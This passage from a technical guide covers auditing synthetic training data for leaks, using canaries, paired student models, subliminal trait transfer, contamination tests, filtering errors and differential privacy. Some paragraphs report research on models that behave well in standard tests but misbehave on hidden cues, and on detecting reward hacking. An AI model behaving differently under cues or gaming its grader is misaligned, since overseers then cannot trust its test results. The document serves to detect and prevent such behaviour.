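A planted leak becomes a real one if it stays in the data. The simplest protection is to run the measurement on a copy and never train on that copy. If the plants have to go into the working dataset, the developer should remove them using the identifiers in the separate file, then check that the item count is as expected. Searching for the planted text is less reliable, because a cleaning step may have changed it. A visible marker such as "CANARY" would make removal easy but also let the filter detect the plants. The developer should remove the plants before any word-frequency comparison,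 because they could distort the results.

Removal is much harder when the canaries went into the generator's training data, because they can affect any of its output. Meeus and colleagues could delete the synthetic items in their invented "canary" category, but that doesn't undo what the generator learned. A film-review classifier trained on synthetic text was 91.5% accurate when the generator had trained without canaries, 89.9% when it had trained on canaries in the invented category, and 89.3% when the canaries had ordinary labels.

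Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model people will use. They also mention training a second model with the same settings only for the audit. For generated training data, a separate audit model is usually safer if the developer can afford one. In their main experiments, canaries replaced 6.4% of the emails, far more than a developer would want in a generator whose output will train another model. In either case, the canaries should be invented, since planting a real patient's record ten times would make that patient easier to identify.

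## Testing a model trained on the data

The last check is to train a small model on the data and question it. A dataset can pass every check on its individual items and still change the student, as in the dolphin experiment, because training adds up the small effects of thousands of items. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) trace the change to slight preference gaps that a biased generator leaves in its text. The gaps that the student can recognize push its weights a little towards the trait, and these pushes accumulate during fine-tuning until the trait shows in its answers.

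### Two students and one set of questions

Any training changes a model, so a single student can't show what the suspect data did. The test needs a second student as a control:

1. Write the probes, which are questions that would reveal the protected information, and keep them out of both datasets.
2. Have a neutral generator produce a control dataset without the protected information, as Gisler and colleagues did. Use the same prompts, filters and number of items.
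3. Train two copies of the same small model with the same settings, one on each dataset.
4. Put the same probes to both students and to the untrained model.
5. For each question, subtract the control's score from the suspect student's score, then average the differences.
6. Repeat with new random seeds and, if possible, newly generated data, since Nief and colleagues found that the generation seed alone could change the result a great deal.

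A developer who bought the data may have to use another model as the neutral generator. A difference between the students could then come from that model's style or general quality, which makes a positive result harder to interpret.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer worries that generated exercises contain facts from after the cutoff date, so the developer writes 400 four-choice questions about later events. The numbers are invented.

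| | Control right | Control wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect student right | 80 | 52 | 132 |
| Suspect student wrong | 20 | 248 | 268 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The control scores 25%, the same as guessing, and the suspect student scores 33%. The difference is (52 − 20)/400 = 8 points, with a standard error of

√(52 + 20 − (52 − 20)²/400)/400 ≈ 2.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 12.1 points. If the developer had treated the two scores as separate samples, it would have run from 1.7 to 14.3. Pairing narrows the interval because the two students share a base model and tend to make the same guesses, which cancel out.

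This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. A pair of students trained with another seed might differ by 3 points or by 11. Suppose five pairs give differences of 8, 3, 11, 5 and 8 points. The average is 7 and the standard error is 1.4. With only five values, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval is 3.2 to 10.8. With three pairs and the same average and spread, the interval would extend 7.7 points either side of the average and include zero.

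A bootstrap can account for variation across both questions and seeds. It redraws both thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting differences as the interval. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) used a bootstrap to compare two training methods on 235 French questions with three seeds. The difference was 3.3 points, with an interval from −3.1 to 9.7. A leak test of that size could easily miss a three-point effect.

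Testing more traits produces more false alarms. A developer who checks 40 traits at the 95% confidence level can expect about two, and should repeat any surprising result with new seeds and new questions before acting on it.

### When a small student shows nothing

Training a small student model for one pass over the data takes little compute, but it may miss leaked information that a larger model would retain. *SOFT* (2025), a paper on protecting fine-tuning data, reports that attacks on fully fine-tuned Pythia models identified training records more accurately as the models got larger and trained for more epochs.

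The developer can check the test's sensitivity by training a third student on the control data plus some planted facts, or canaries. If that student answers questions about those facts no better than the control student, the test is too weak for a negative result to be evidence that the data has no leakage.

Testing for inherited traits requires a more careful choice of student, because these traits pass mainly between copies of the same base model. The small and large versions of a model family usually have different starting weights. If the generator and the final student both come from the 8-billion-parameter version, a 1-billion-parameter test student could fail to pick up a trait that the final student inherits. It would be safer to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on a large sample of the data.

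The result of a test can also depend on when in training it is run. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tracked models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters throughout fine-tuning and found that the probability of a trait sometimes rose sharply and then fell. A developer should therefore test several checkpoints, including one that has had as much training as the final model will get.

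### Probes nobody thought of

The test can reveal only the traits a tester asks about, and asking about the generator's own trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a neighbouring trait more strongly than the generator's own. If the generator was system-prompted to love emerald, a tester who asked only about emerald might miss a larger shift towards a similar colour. Open questions such as "What's your favorite color?" are better, provided the tester compares the whole range of answers.

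Some behaviour appears only in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three ways to stop narrow bad training data from making a model misbehave broadly: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. With all three, a model could behave well in standard tests but still misbehave when the prompt contained certain cues. The paper warns that these cues can be hard to list in advance. Probes should include at least ordinary prompts and prompts in the style of the training data.

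Researchers have also tried to read a trait from the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* introduces a "weight lens", which ranks words by how strongly the student's LoRA update promotes them. In tests on 30 students, all text encoders for image generators, across six traits, the lens identified nearly every trait from a list of 12,688 words, including traits that never appeared in the images.

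Testing a trained model works best when one word can name the trait. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reliably recovered such traits without any prior information about them, but the same method could not detect, identify or block a more diffuse behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a detector that finds conditional behaviour without requiring a guess about the cue or the behaviour. Its result for reward hacking (gaming the grader) is less certain because the test model had trained almost entirely on prompts about grading, so the detector may have picked up the topic of those prompts rather than the reward hacking.

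### Questions rewritten by a model

A common sign of contamination is that a model answers questions about material from before its training cutoff better than questions about later material. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gap can disappear when a language model writes the questions.

They had o4-mini turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions, each requiring more than five steps of reasoning, and tested eight models on them. The models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the cutoff (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8). They then blanked out phrases in the abstracts of papers from the same kind of source and asked models to fill them in. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower for papers published after the cutoff.

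On 400 of their own papers, the drops were only 0.7 to 2.3 points. With five blanks per paper, each drop has a standard error of at least two points, so the drops are weak evidence. The two kinds of question also test different abilities, since a model could recall an abstract and still be unable to use it in a long derivation.

Their other experiments are easier to interpret because the answers stayed the same. Rewriting programming problems from LiveCodeBench removed the clear drop that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown on the originals. The results for multiple-choice questions about dated Wikipedia events were mixed:

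| Model | Change after cutoff, original wording | Change after cutoff, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

Rewriting weakened the sign of contamination in all three models but did not remove it from GPT-4o-mini.

Zhang and colleagues also used influence functions to trace answers to 40 papers known to be in a model's training data. The source paper ranked first among 10,000 documents for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of model-written questions. The blanked abstract still shares most of its wording with the source, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, the lack of a drop in scores on rewritten questions does not show that the training data was clean.

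Comparing two students avoids relying on dates, but a student that has memorized a passage may still fail a reworded question about it. The developer should therefore ask each probe question in both its original wording and a new one. A gain on the original wording alone suggests that the student memorized the text, while a gain on both suggests that it gained knowledge it can use.

### Removing the leaked items

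If the test finds a leak, the easiest response is to find the items responsible, delete them and train a new student from the original base model. Training the contaminated student further is a poor substitute, because good data can leave the behaviour in place but make it appear only in response to a cue. Deletion works well for test questions and dated facts because a search can find them. For inherited traits, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that removing items by their meaning is not enough.

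Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured how unwanted behaviour in a student changes when a filter misses a few items. They used inoculation prompting, in which training prompts explicitly request the unwanted behaviour so that the student associates it with the request. The developer then leaves the request out in normal use. Their version gives ordinary prompts to examples that a filter considers clean and adds the request to all the others. They deliberately introduced filtering errors and measured unwanted behaviour under prompts that did not ask for it. Without errors, the score was 22.4 out of 100, averaged over six pairs of model and behaviour and three seeds. The table shows how the errors changed this score.

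| Error rate | Unwanted items treated as clean | Clean items treated as unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +7.3 | −0.7 |
| 25% | +21.4 | −1.5 |
| 50% | +36.5 | −2.3 |

Missed items raised the score at every rate, while wrongly flagged items hardly changed it. At the 5% rate, about 12 of the 250 examples were wrong. Each appeared about five times in training, so together they filled about 60 of roughly 5,000 training positions. They still raised unwanted behaviour by about a third.

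The effect was probably so strong because those 12 examples showed the behaviour without the request, which is what the method is supposed to prevent. In ordinary filtering, where the developer deletes flagged items, a dozen misses might do less harm, and false positives would remove useful data. The errors were also random, whereas a real filter tends to miss the same subtle kind of item repeatedly. The experiment doesn't show whether such errors would do more or less harm.

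### Regenerating the data

When the signal is spread over the whole dataset, the developer has to regenerate the data. For protected facts, this means removing them from the prompts and restricting the source, for example to documents from before the cutoff. Changing the generator won't help if the new one learned the same facts in training. For example, two modern models will both have learned who won an election in 2024.

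*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the prompts and the generating model affected the traits passed to the student. A developer can separate the two effects by making two small datasets, one with new prompts and the old generator and the other with the old prompts and a new generator, and running the student test on each. The new generator should have a different base model from the student.

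If regenerating the data is too expensive, a developer can try to block the trait during training. Many methods for this require knowing the trait, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out, but a positive student test may already have identified it. Liu and colleagues limit how far training can move the student along the direction associated with the trait. In one experiment, this reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss on the main task. A student that still gives malicious responses about 6% of the time isn't ready for use, so the method is better as an extra precaution than as a repair.

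Yanagisawa and colleagues tested a more general penalty on changes in the student's output probabilities, which reduced transfer more than paraphrasing the data or freezing layers did. The penalty worked better early in training than late, and making it stronger also reduced how much the student learned about the task. Feng and colleagues found that similar penalties strengthened transfer, so a developer should repeat the student test after adding one.

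### Training with differential privacy

Private records have a remedy with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be the training process. For any set *S* of possible trained models, the guarantee is

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

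In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The usual training method caps each example's effect on every update, then adds random noise.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained from the start with differential privacy, with ε at most 2. Since *e*² is about 7.4, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of absent records can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of present ones. The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate copies.

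For generated data, the developer should apply this method to the generator. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (2023) fine-tunes a publicly pretrained model on the private records with differential privacy, then samples new text from it. The guarantee also covers the synthetic text and any student model trained on it, as long as nobody uses the private records again, for example by pasting a patient's file into the prompt.

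Applying differential privacy only to the student protects individual synthetic items rather than patients. It limits the influence of each item, but one patient's file may have shaped thousands of them.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each copy of a repeated sequence counts separately. Some documents could appear up to seven times. With seven copies, ε rises from 2 to as much as 14, and because *e*¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, the guarantee no longer provides a meaningful limit. A developer should remove duplicates first and, if one person has many records, treat them all as a single unit.

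Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what many records have in common. It therefore won't reliably remove a news event reported in hundreds of documents, a widely copied test question or a preference that affects the whole dataset. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi, 2025) reports that clusters in mostly tabular synthetic data revealed information about the real records even when the generator had used differential privacy. Its main measure counts how many cluster centres lie close to a real record. A generator that had learned about a common type of patient would score highly without having seen any particular patient's record, so the finding doesn't contradict the privacy guarantee. It could still matter to a hospital that considers the pattern itself confidential.

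The protection lowers accuracy. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 in text on science topics. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's older training recipe. Fine-tuning a generator on a narrow set of records may reduce accuracy less, but the developer would have to measure the loss.

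### Leaks from the base model

*VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what the base model memorized. Training on generated data may even make those memories easier to extract. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Aghdam and colleagues (2024) had a Pythia model continue emails from Enron, an American energy company, and fine-tuned smaller Pythia models on the results. They then gave each model people's names and asked for their email addresses. The table shows how many attempts succeeded in a test set of 1,000 emails.

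| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 36 | 52 |
| 1.4 billion | 41 | 53 |
| 2.8 billion | 48 | 58 |

These are worst cases, because Akkus and colleagues chose the prompt format and learning rate that extracted the most. They also accepted near matches, so an address with two digits missing could count. The generated emails contained more than 60,000 pairs of names and addresses, and a student model could have learned how a company builds addresses from names without remembering any particular address. In fact, extraction also rose for one prompt format with an OPT model that had never trained on emails.

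Their second experiment is better evidence of memory. They fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on legal exercises written by Llama 3, then used four attacks to try to distinguish 100 court opinions in Pythia's original training data from 100 that were not in it. Before fine-tuning, the attacks had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Afterwards, the attacks' best AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. These were the highest from 96 combinations of settings, but the other combinations also produced AUCs well above those for the untuned model.

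No filter on the generated exercises could find this leak, because the exposed opinions may not appear in them. The paired test could also miss it, since a control student trained on clean legal exercises might expose the same opinions. The leak would show up only in the comparison with the untrained model. Akkus and colleagues recommend a lower learning rate and more varied generated text, which reduce the leak but do not eliminate it.
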